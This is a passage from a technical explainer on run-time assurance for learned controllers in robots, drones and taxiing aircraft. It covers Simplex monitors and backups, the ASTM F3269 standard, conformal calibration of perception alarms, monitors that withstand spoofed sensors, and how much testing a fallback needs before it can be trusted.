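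The learned rule did better than the fixed distance at every setting compared, with fewer exits for the same number of parachute openings. This is good evidence that a trigger should take speed and wind into account. It doesn't show that the trigger should be learned, because a rule calculated from the same information might have done as well. The learned rule also has no induction argument to support it, since training only improves its average score. The drone flew a single short route, and the simulated parachute slowed only the drone's vertical motion, although a real parachute would drift with the wind.

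### From simulation to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex in simulation and then on a real robot, with two backups instead of one. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more situations, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered faster. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path, as it might on a pavement. The researchers imitated a dangerous controller by reversing its steering, so that it turned away from the path when it should have turned towards it.

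The first simulation used the same simplified equations as the proof. The monitor looked one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within a metre of the path in all 4,000 runs. Using both backups let the unverified controller drift 44 centimetres on average before the monitor took over, a modest gain over the 39 centimetres allowed by the faster backup alone.

A more realistic simulation then added wheel slip and sensor noise, and looking one cycle ahead was no longer enough. The researchers made the monitor look further ahead, which makes it switch sooner, and repeated the tests with the real robot on circular tracks:

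| How far ahead the monitor looks | Worst deviation in realistic simulation | Worst deviation on the real robot | Violations / interventions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 27 / 48 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 36 / 58 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 3 / 129 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 / 70 |

(The simulation column is for a circular track with one backup at a time. The figures for the real robot include both backups working together.)

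The proof was still valid, but only for a robot without wheel slip, and the real robot's wheels slipped. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead leaves a margin for everything missing from the model, but the researchers found that figure by trial and error. There were no violations in 70 interventions, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent at 95 percent confidence.

All three violations at 0.5 seconds came when the robot used both backups, although each was safe when used alone. The researchers trace the violations to switches directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Because the model was inaccurate, adding a second backup created another opportunity for error in the monitor's checks. With an accurate model, a second backup can only help, because the monitor uses it only from states where it has been proved safe.

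Finally, the researchers had the robot driven by a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and they set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs on an urban test track, the backups took over once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 41 centimetres. That count excludes interventions at the start and end of each run, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the path. They say the framework guarantees physical safety, but three interventions can't support that. Their evidence on computing time is stronger. Of more than 81,000 decisions on the circular tracks, the slowest took 4.1 of the 50 milliseconds available.

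They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the model so that the proof covers them. That would be much better than tuning the monitor by trial and error, but someone would still have to measure how much the wheels slip on surfaces such as wet leaves.

### A standard for aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this kind of design into a standard for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex component at the design stage. That component might be a neural network, or automotive software with a long service history whose source code is unavailable. After the first certification, the designer should be able to update the component with little change to the approval.

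The standard requires four verified parts around the unverified one. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, at least one recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch ensures that commands come from exactly one source. Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions under which both the monitor and a backup are known to work. If the monitor works only in daylight and the backup only in winds below 20 knots, the coverage is daylight with winds below 20 knots, and nobody may use the system outside those conditions.

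The backup may use only data that the input manager has checked. This works well when a compass reports an impossible heading, such as 400 degrees, but less well when the obstacle detector misses a cable, because the miss leaves no sign in the detector's output.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. When that edition was written, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components, so following the standard does not by itself secure approval.

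One example, given in an appendix, is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, where the pilot is the unverified component. A licence is some evidence of a pilot's competence, but it doesn't rule out disorientation or unconsciousness. The system's record of saving pilots is therefore strong evidence that a verified backup can rescue an aircraft from an unverified controller without diagnosing what went wrong.

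A ground-collision backup's record with human pilots is weaker evidence for learned controllers, because pilots seldom need the backup. Suppose a backup fails once in 1,000 activations. If pilots need it once in 10,000 flight hours, it fails once in 10 million hours. The same backup would fail once in 1,000 hours with a neural network that needs it every hour. This is a good reason for ASTM's advice that designers not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed component.

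### Which failures still need a list

The avionics company Collins Aerospace makes the central claim for this approach in its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which say that the architecture keeps any surprises in a learned component from affecting safety. If that is right, nobody needs a failure model for the network.

The claim is correct for bad commands as long as the premises hold. The monitor treats every command the same way, whether the network has confused a crane with a cloud or is steering at random after an update. This is a large improvement over trying to list the images that might confuse the network.

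A network can also fail without giving a bad command, through ordinary computer faults that engineers can list. Mehmood and colleagues mention controllers that get stuck in an endless loop and send nothing, which a time limit and a default plan can handle. They also suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that a crash can't stop the monitor too.

A controller is harder to deal with when it weakens the backup through commands that each look safe. For example, a network that always brakes at the last moment may overheat the warehouse robot's brakes. Every command passes the check, but by the end of the day the robot can no longer brake at 2 m/s². The proof covers this only if the model includes brake temperature, so someone has to know that hot brakes are weaker and that this controller heats them.

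Engineers therefore need to model failures in the machine, the sensors and the monitor instead. They need to know how brakes fade, how distance sensors drift, and how long a check can take on a busy computer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), puts a Simplex layer beneath large learned models and gives it failure modes and alarm thresholds found in testing, so the design still depends on someone keeping a list of failures.

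Relying on a verified backup instead of the network is still a good exchange in many cases, because engineers have long experience with brakes and sensors. It is much less attractive when the monitor depends on the network to locate hazards. Auto GCAS uses a stored terrain map, which stays the same when the pilot loses consciousness, but a delivery drone has no stored map of today's cranes. If the drone's monitor gets their positions from the same obstacle detector that steers the drone, any crane the detector misses will also be absent from the safety check, and the monitor will approve a course straight through it.

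## Falling back when the perception system has failed

An aircraft that uses a camera to taxi can drift towards the edge of the runway while its neural network estimates that it is on the centre line. A backup that steers by the same estimate would keep the aircraft on the wrong course, and a monitor that relies on that estimate would not detect the error, as with the crane that the drone's detector missed.

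When perception fails, the system needs a fallback that works without the lost measurement. It also has to keep that fallback feasible while the measurement is still good, and detect the failure in time to use it. Sinha and colleagues address all three requirements in Fallback-Safe MPC, the method used on the drone that crossed a road only when it could land on the far side.

### Safe places that need no camera

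When the drone's vision fails, its estimated position can be wrong by any amount. It still has speed and tilt sensors, whose readings Sinha and colleagues call fallback measurements. These readings do not give the drone's position, so it needs the camera in normal flight.

A recovery set is a set of safe states in which a simple policy can keep the system indefinitely, using only the fallback measurements. Let *L* be the set, *x* a state in it, *g*(*x*) the fallback measurements in that state and π the recovery policy. If *f* gives the state one time step later, then *L* is a recovery set when

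*f*(*x*, π(*g*(*x*)), *w*) is in *L*

for every *x* in *L* and every disturbance *w* within the assumed limit. This is a mathematical version of the safe end state. The recoverable set is larger, because it also contains the states from which the system can still reach *L*.

A drone standing in a permitted field with its motors off is in a recovery set. The policy is to do nothing, and the drone doesn't need to know which field it is in. For the taxiing aircraft, the recovery set consists of all states in which it is stationary on the runway.

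Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that lost its vision while landing. Its recovery set was every state at least 2 metres above the ground, and its recovery policy was to keep level and climb gently. The drone crashed under a controller designed on the assumption that vision would keep working, but under Fallback-Safe MPC it abandoned the landing and flew away. The set satisfies the definition of a recovery set, but a real drone that climbs without a position estimate will eventually drain its battery, so it would still need somewhere to land.

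### Keeping a way there open

At every time step, the controller makes two plans from its current estimate. The nominal plan continues the task. The fallback plan leads into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, without using the camera. Both plans must begin with the same command, and the controller carries out only that command before planning again.

If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone has already taken the first step of a fallback plan based on the last trusted estimate. It follows the rest of that plan, then switches to the recovery policy. It never returns to normal operation, even if the rain stops.

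The fallback plan has to work from every position the system might actually be in, so designers must decide how wrong an estimate can be and still count as reliable. For the taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues set this perception error bound at 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees in heading.

The bound determines how close to the edge the aircraft may go. Suppose the runway extends 6 metres on either side of the centre line, and the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s. Its fallback plan is to continue for one second and then brake at 2 m/s², an invented figure, so it travels about 11 metres before stopping. If its heading is wrong by 7 degrees, it drifts 1.4 metres sideways over that distance. It may also have started 1.3 metres from where the network placed it. The controller must therefore keep the estimated position within 3.3 metres of the centre line. Other bounds give:

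| Error bound | Sideways drift while stopping | Greatest permitted distance from the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m and 3.5° | 0.7 m | 4.7 m |
| 1.3 m and 7° | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 2.6 m and 14° | 2.7 m | 0.7 m |

A loose bound restricts the aircraft even in clear weather. Tightening the bound gives the aircraft more room, but more of the network's estimates then count as failures, so the aircraft stops more often.

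The safety proof is another induction. If a valid fallback plan exists now, the rest of that plan followed by the recovery policy is a valid plan at the next step. The aircraft therefore always has a way to stop on the runway if the monitor raises the alarm by the first step at which the error exceeds the bound.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The monitor can't measure the error directly, because that would require the true position. Sinha and colleagues instead use an anomaly score that tends to rise when the estimate is bad. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and then redraw images of the runway taken on a clear morning. It redraws unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so they use the difference between the original and redrawn images as the score.

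Other detectors of out-of-distribution inputs rely on rules of thumb. They compare the predictions of several networks, or measure how far an image lies from the training data in a network's internal representation. Sinha and colleagues cite a proof that, in several settings, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect such inputs.

An unfamiliar image is also not always dangerous. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, worked out the positions from which a simulated Cessna, steered by a neural network using camera images, would leave the runway within ten seconds. On one runway in the morning, the network sometimes mistook a side marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off. At night, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting position because the marking was too dark to mislead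 the network. A detector trained on morning images would probably have raised an unnecessary alarm at night.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their map of dangerous positions with three common warning signs: a large error in the estimate, disagreement among five versions of the network, and a measure of how unusual an image is for the network. None matched the map well. A large error can be harmless in the middle of the runway, where the aircraft has room to correct it, while a small one near the edge can take the aircraft off the runway.

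### Calibrating the alarm

Designers still have to choose the anomaly score that triggers the fallback. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using examples of past failures, and it gives a guarantee even if nobody understands the score.

Suppose engineers collect 19 perception failures, record the score at each, and set the alarm level at the lowest of the 19. If the next failure comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it has the lowest score, and so goes undetected, is 1 in 20. With *n* failures the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), so a miss rate of at most δ requires

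*n* ≥ 1/δ − 1

| Permitted miss rate | Calibration failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 5 percent | 19 |
| 1 percent | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |

Having more failures to calibrate on helps reduce false alarms because the alarm level can be set higher. With 99 failures and a 5 percent target, the level can rise to the fifth-lowest of their scores. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the level would then be so low that ordinary images would set off the alarm.

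The calculation requires independent failures, but a camera takes many nearly identical images during one rainy run. Sinha and colleagues therefore take one score from each run with a perception failure, at the first step where the error exceeds the bound. Their formula for the miss rate is slightly looser, δ + 1/(*n* + 1), so the number of failures must be strictly greater than 1/δ − 1. For δ = 5 percent, they need 20 failed runs, while the basic scheme needs 19 failures. With only 19, their monitor would raise the alarm on every image.

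One extra run hardly matters, but counting runs instead of images makes the data much harder to collect. Only a simulator could supply a million failed runs, and the alarm level would then be right for simulated failures but not necessarily for real ones.

The 5 percent is a share of failures. If perception fails on one journey in 1,000, the monitor would miss a failure on at most one journey in 20,000. This makes the guarantee better than it sounds, but it is also an average in two ways that could hide a bad monitor:

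- It averages over the luck of the calibration. With 20 failures and the alarm set at the lowest score, about one team in eight would end up with a monitor that misses more than 10 percent.
- It averages over kinds of failure. If snow causes 4 percent of failures, a monitor that misses every one of them can still meet a 5 percent target.

### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. To show what happens without a fallback, they ran the aircraft 20 times and started rain 20 seconds into each run. The network's estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

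The main test used more varied conditions. Every run began in clear weather, but a randomly chosen third later included disturbances such as darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise, at one of five levels of severity. The disturbances began between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and reached full strength over the next five seconds. The fallback was to brake to a stop. A speed sensor remained accurate throughout.

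The researchers used 100 runs to calibrate the alarm and another 900 to test it. During calibration, a supervisor with access to the true position triggered the fallback as soon as the error exceeded the bound. The results were good:

- The miss rate stayed below the calculated limit at every setting.
- False alarms, meaning stops without any perception failure, were close to zero even with a permitted miss rate of 5 percent.
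- With a permitted risk of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway.
- In more than 80 percent of the runs where the fallback started, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

In the remaining stops, nearly a fifth of the total, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway, usually because the network's error exceeded the bound but did no harm.

The paper does not report how many of the 100 calibration runs had perception failures. About 33 should have had difficult conditions, and the mildest of these may not have caused a failure, so the alarm level is probably based on at most a few dozen examples. Around 300 of the test runs should have had difficult conditions, and no departures in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. This is good evidence that the calibration works for the weather it covered, but far too little to show a rate anywhere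 near aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour.

The record also looks better than the permitted 10 percent because a late alarm counts as a miss, even though an aircraft whose error has just passed 1.3 metres may still have several metres of runway left to stop in.

### When the next failure is of a new kind

The guarantee depends on the fallback measurements staying accurate, future failures resembling those used for calibration, and the brakes working as planned. Bad weather can affect the brakes and the camera at the same time. Snow hides the centre line and makes the runway slippery, but the controller's model of the aircraft assumes the same braking strength in all weather.

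Sinha and colleagues include the resemblance between failures in their formula. If the failures in service differ from those in calibration, the miss rate is at most

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any one event. It is 0 if the conditions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the first two terms add up to 5 percent, and a tenth of failures in service come from a new cause, such as a scratched lens, that barely raises the score. Then *d* is at most 0.1, and the monitor could miss up to 15 percent of failures. If every failure is new, *d* may be close to 1 and the formula promises nothing. Nobody can measure *d* beforehand for failures that have not happened.

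An undetected failure also affects the fallback, because the controller keeps making both plans from a false position. If the drone is 20 metres from where its network estimates it to be, the field at the end of its fallback plan may really be a road. A late alarm doesn't fix this, because the stored plan already contains the error. Braking on a runway is much less sensitive to a false position, which is a good reason to prefer fallbacks that need little information about where the system is.

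Chakraborty and colleagues provide evidence of what happens in moderately new conditions. They trained a detector to recognise images that would lead the aircraft off the runway, using 240,000 images from three airports in the morning and at night. They calibrated it to catch 99.5 percent of dangerous images, then tested it in the evening at those airports and two others. Each cell gives the result for clear and then overcast weather:

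| Airport | In the training data | Dangerous images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% / 98.3% | 90.5% / 94.8% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% / 99.8% | 94.3% / 97.9% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% / 99.9% | 72.3% / 70.1% |

The detector missed its target in five of the ten conditions. At Newark in clear weather, it overlooked 1.9 percent of dangerous images, nearly four times the permitted share. At San Francisco, it caught almost all dangerous images but misclassified more than a quarter of all images, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. One test runway had yellow lines, which were absent from the training data. The lines confused the steering network, and the detector did not predict these failures well.

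These results are fairly encouraging for small changes such as a different time of day, because the detector always caught at least 98 percent. The yellow lines are a better guide to new failures, and the detector did worse there. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration raised the average share caught from 99.2 to 99.5 percent, but engineers can do that only for conditions they have already encountered.

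A check based on physics does not need examples of failure. If a drone's speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s, the drone's position after ten seconds can differ by at most a metre from what its speed and direction imply. A sudden jump of five metres in the camera's position estimate must be an error, whatever caused it. The check can only supplement the anomaly score, because it would miss a slow drift and would not reveal a crane that the detector had overlooked.

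### What to do after the alarm

In one of their two fallbacks, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the camera's estimate with a noisy position and heading from another source, such as GPS, which greatly reduced the number of dangerous starting positions. Such a sensor is probably the best fallback if it is available and independent of the camera. Sinha and colleagues deal with the harder case in which nothing else can supply the position.

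The other fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each image that the detector judged dangerous. The system could process 25 images per second, so an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. With this fallback, the aircraft left the runway from about 15 percent of starting positions, down from about 26 percent.

That is a useful improvement, but the aircraft still left the runway from more than half of the positions that had been dangerous before. The fallback starts when an image looks dangerous, but nothing ensures that the aircraft can still stop in time. Fallback-Safe MPC checks at every step whether there is still time for the fallback to work. Chakraborty and colleagues present their fallbacks as examples and leave general design principles to future work.

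### When someone falsifies the measurements

Calibration assumes that failures occur with some regular frequency, which isn't true when an attacker chooses when and how a sensor gives false readings. Al-Eryani asks when run-time assurance can still work under such attacks. His example is a mobile network in which a learned controller shares traffic between cells, and some of the measurements come from phones an attacker may control.

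The basic result is easiest to see with altimeters. If two altimeters disagree and one may be lying, the monitor can't tell which to believe. With three, it can follow the two that agree. In general, if an attacker controls up to *q* measurement channels, the remaining channels must still determine the state after the removal of any 2*q* of them. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor that must guarantee safety and may interrupt the controller only when the system has really left its trigger set. (The proof that it is necessary also assumes that the controller can drive the system into the states the attacker hides.)

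He then shows how designers can relax the condition. A monitor only has to determine whether the system is safe, which may take less information than determining the full state. In his six-cell example, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if every cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. Trusted channels, which the attacker cannot influence, help even more. With two trusted counters, the system tolerated one false channel. With three, the counters alone determined the state, so all six phone-based channels could be false.

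If the condition fails, the monitor can still protect the system by considering every state consistent with its measurements and starting the fallback if any of them lies outside the trigger set. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single estimate never started the fallback, and the load rose to more than 50 times the safety limit. A monitor that checked every consistent state started the fallback at step 13, with the load at no more than 58 percent of the limit. However, this method also lets an attacker force the system into its fallback at will.

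The results come from a simplified linear model, and the attacker needs precise knowledge of the network. If the attacker's model had a 1 percent error, the monitor would detect the attack about nine times in ten.

A guarantee that holds for any false reading, whether or not an attacker caused it, also covers readings spoiled by rain. But rain on one camera usually means rain on all of them, so adding cameras may never satisfy the guarantee's condition. Adding a sensor that rain does not affect helps more. Sinha's drone does not satisfy the condition either, because its trusted sensors do not reveal its position. It relies instead on a statistical guarantee before the alarm and on a landing place where its position no longer matters. An attacker who could make false images that the anomaly detector does not flag would defeat the statistical guarantee.

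### Letting the backup use learned perception

In Perception Simplex, a 2024 design, a learned system drives the car while a simpler backup program looks for obstacles in lidar data, which consists of distances measured with laser pulses. The backup program uses geometry instead of learning, so engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the backup program brakes the car.

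The proof also implies a speed limit. With invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 30 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 62 km/h, ignoring any delay. For an obstacle only 0.3 metres tall, the distance falls to 10 metres and the speed to 36 km/h.

This would solve the problem of the missed crane, at least for obstacles the lidar can detect. But the backup doesn't detect lanes, so it also brakes for a car parked safely to one side. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the backup use the learned system's lane detection. The backup then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle, without braking, for those in the next lane. It can also report a missed obstacle to the learned planner and check the new plan before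 allowing it.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, a car with only the learned system hit it in all ten runs, while cars with either backup, Perception Simplex or the new design, always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with the new design. In a separate simulator, reporting an obstacle in the lane to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

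Bansal and colleagues allow the backup to use a learned output only if neither that output nor the one being checked feeds into the other. The backup cannot use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a single error could then mislead both. They also assume that the sensors work, that obstacles do not move towards the car, and that lane detection is correct. They defend the last assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, which any car needs to be safe.

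The comparison is weak because the definition of independence leaves out common causes. Low sun can disrupt lane detection and obstacle detection at the same time, even if neither uses the other's output. The lidar would still detect an obstacle ahead, but a false lane boundary could make the car place that obstacle in the next lane and release the throttle when it should brake.

The paper's formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose both learned functions have failed. Let *a* be the chance that the lane error causes a failure by itself, *m* the chance that the missed obstacle causes one if the backup does not act, and *e* the chance that the lane error misleads the backup. The risk is *a* under Perception Simplex and *a* + *me* − *ame* under the new design. If *a* is 0.2, *m* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.5, the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal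 and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But a driver would still be worse off under the new design, and the experiments did not test this case because they made only the obstacle detection fail.

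## Testing and proving a fallback for a learned controller

In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, cars with a backup stopped for a missed obstacle in all ten runs. A backup that fails one time in four would also succeed in all ten runs in about one of every 18 such tests. Ten runs can show that a design works in principle, but they are too few to show reliably how often it will fail, which the operator of a delivery drone over a city needs to know.

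### What designers have to show

Suppose the drone's learned controller has a backup that slows down and lands. Its designers have to show five things:

- The monitor raises the alarm while the drone can still reach a landing place.
- The backup works from every state in which it may take over.
- The drone is safe where it lands, and stays safe until someone collects it.
- Switching controllers does no harm itself, for example by jolting the drone or by ending flights that would have gone well.
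- The backup still functions on the day, although it may have been idle for months.

Engineers can draw on four kinds of evidence when testing a fallback. A proof covers every state in a mathematical model, while a simulation tries many states one at a time. In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose, for example by freezing the camera image, and check how the system responds. Field data come from real flights.

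| What designers have to show | Proof | Simulation | Fault injection | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm comes in time | Covers the timing, but not whether an unfamiliar image means danger | Good for failures the simulator can reproduce | Good for faults that someone has thought of | Reveals missed and false alarms, but slowly |
| The backup works from every hand-over state | The only evidence that covers them all, if the model is right | Covers the states tried | Covers a few states on the real machine | Too few cases |
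| The end state holds | Easy for a drone on the ground with its motors off | Weak, because simulators leave out most of street life | Can test a further fault after landing | The best evidence |
| Switching does no harm | Can cover the motion of the drone | Good for jolts | Can force needless switches | Shows how often they happen |
| The idle backup still functions | No | No | Shows whether an inspection would find a fault | Inspection records |

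A proof is only as reliable as its model, as Jäger and colleagues found when their real robot's wheels slipped. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to use testing and proof to correct each other. Counterexamples from tests show where a proof's assumptions are wrong, and the formal constraints help engineers decide where to test. Zheng and colleagues also argue that testing the network alone, for example by measuring its accuracy on varied images, gives only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. A detector that recognises 99.9 percent of obstacles may still miss a crane on a drone's route.

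### How many clean trials it takes

If a fallback has probability *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

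The test pilots of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By this rule, the system fails in fewer than about one recovery in 560. But the recoveries took place on only 103 flights. If the most likely fault were one that lasts a whole flight, such as a misaligned sensor, each flight would count as one independent trial, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent of flights.

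The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to fly that long, and a software change could force the engineers to start again.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such reliability cannot feasibly be quantified. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still require excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They thought that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would support stronger claims, but not claims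 of ultrahigh dependability.

Standards do not fully reflect how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through probabilistic testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends such testing at its most demanding safety level. Another part of the standard acknowledges the difficulty.

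### What a fallback saves

A fallback makes the required testing more manageable because the system fails only if the learned controller needs help and the fallback then fails too. Suppose the drone needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours, and its designers want at most one crash in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The fallback can then fail at most once in 10,000 activations, and about 30,000 trials without a failure would show that it meets this limit. If one trial fails, the designers need about 47,000 trials in total, provided they leave the design unchanged.

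The saving in test time depends on staging the emergencies. Waiting for the drone to need its backup 30,000 times would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the 10⁻⁷ target directly. If the designers start each emergency on purpose and it lasts two minutes, 30,000 of them take only 1,000 hours. The test's reliability therefore depends on how closely the staged emergencies resemble real ones.

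Common causes make the resemblance hard to achieve. Let *r* be the hourly rate at which the drone needs its backup. Let *c* be the share of those occasions on which the same condition also defeats the monitor or the backup, and *f* the chance that the fallback fails on the others. The hourly risk is

*r* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

With *r* at 1 in 1,000 and *f* at 1 in 10,000, the result depends mostly on *c*:

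| Share of upsets that also defeat the fallback (*c*) | Crashes per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | Meets it |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Twice as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | About 100 times |

If 1 percent of the conditions that disrupt the controller also make the fallback fail, the risk is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, even if the fallback never fails for any other reason.

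Thirty thousand trials without a failure may not reveal that the conditions that trigger a fallback can also make it fail. If this happened in 1 percent of real upsets, and engineers could draw their trials at random from real upsets, they would see about 300 failures. But trials in which an engineer starts the landing by pressing a key on a calm afternoon don't include freezing rain that blurs the camera and also coats the propellers with ice.

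Engineers usually guard against common-cause failures by making the backup different from the main system. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU*, a company's description of its own automation software, that operating experience in nuclear plants shows software faults shared by identical copies to be the main common-cause concern. They describe diverse designs as the established defence. However, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates required. Such programs may fail together because different programmers find the same part of a problem hard.

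A simple backup allows another argument, because it may have no design faults. If it has none, bad design cannot make it fail, whatever causes the controller to fail. If it has some, at worst it fails every time the drone needs it. The hourly risk from design faults is therefore at most *r* times the probability that the backup has a fault. If both are 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million, even if the two controllers tend to fail in the same circumstances. This is a strong reason to keep the backup simple. But the probability that it has no faults comes from expert judgement, and the argument doesn't cover other causes of failure, such as ice on the propellers.

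Needless activations use up part of the allowance too. Suppose the monitor lands the drone unnecessarily once in 100 hours, ten times as often as a landing is needed. If one in 100,000 of those unnecessary landings injures somebody, the landings cause 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. That would equal the whole allowance for crashes, even if the backup worked every time the drone needed it.

### Backups that fail while idle

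A pilot notices a failed engine at once, but a drone's corroded parachute release may go unnoticed until someone needs the parachute. Only an inspection or a test will reveal such a dormant, or latent, fault before then.

Suppose the release fails silently once in 100,000 hours on average, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. When an emergency comes, on average 500 hours have passed since the last test. The chance that the release has already failed is about

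500 / 100,000 = 0.5 percent

In general, the chance is half the inspection interval multiplied by the hourly failure rate. One in 200 is 50 times the limit of one in 10,000 allowed for the backup. To meet that limit, mechanics would have to test the release every 20 hours, and this kind of failure alone would still use up the whole limit.

The test also has to find the fault. A check that the release has electrical power, for example, would not reveal that corrosion has jammed its pin. If the test misses a tenth of the ways the release can fail, the chance that one of those faults is present grows for as long as the drone is in service. Over 10,000 hours, those faults alone bring the average chance of a failed release back to one in 200, however often mechanics test it.

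A software update can disable a fallback. For example, a new version of a drone's learned controller might send height readings in a format that the old backup landing routine can't read. The operator could catch such faults by having the backup routine make every tenth ordinary landing. This test would take little extra effort, but all the landings would start from easy conditions.

### Starting the trials in the right states

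In a real emergency, the drone's state when the backup takes over depends on how the learned controller fails. One network might slow the drone almost to a stop in front of an unfamiliar object, while another might keep it flying at full speed until the monitor intervenes at the last moment.

Retraining can change this pattern for the worse even when it improves the network. Suppose the backup fails once in 100,000 hand-overs at low speed and once in 100 at high speed. The new network below has learned to deal with most of the objects that made the old one hesitate:

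| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| How often the drone needs its backup | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 2,000 hours |
| Share of hand-overs at high speed | 0.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Failures per hand-over | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Crashes per hour | 6 in 100 million | 5 in 10 million |

The new network hands over to the backup half as often as the old one, but the drone crashes about eight times as often and no longer meets its target. The backup is unchanged, and its 30,000 failure-free trials, which used the old network's hand-overs, were valid.

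A Simplex-style proof avoids this problem because it covers every state in the recoverable set, however the drone got there. Engineers who rely on trials could divide the hand-overs into ten kinds and run 30,000 clean trials of each, so that a change in the mix would no longer matter. But they would need 300,000 trials, and a retrained network might produce an eleventh kind. Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers write down their assumptions about a learned component and revise them whenever the model, its training data or its surroundings change. This would at least remind the team to run new trials after an update.

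Stress testing reduces the number of trials by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose a dangerous gust occurs on one flight in 10,000. If engineers simulate 3,000 flights with such a gust and the drone survives them all, it crashes in fewer than about one gust in 1,000, so gusts cause a crash on fewer than about one flight in 10 million. Engineers would need 30 million ordinary flights to get the same bound. However, they have to know how common the gusts are and how gusts affect the drone. They can use weather records for wind, but nobody has such records for the scenes that confuse a neural network.

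In a worst-case search, a program searches for conditions that make the simulated drone fail. It might vary the wind, the light and the positions of cranes, keep the changes that bring the drone closest to a crash, and vary those again. This finds rare failures much faster than random trials do, and every failure it finds is a real weakness of the simulated drone. If it finds none, the drone may be safe, or the program may have searched badly or may not have been set up to vary the condition that matters. The search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it favours unusual cases.

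### A learned monitor for a humanoid robot

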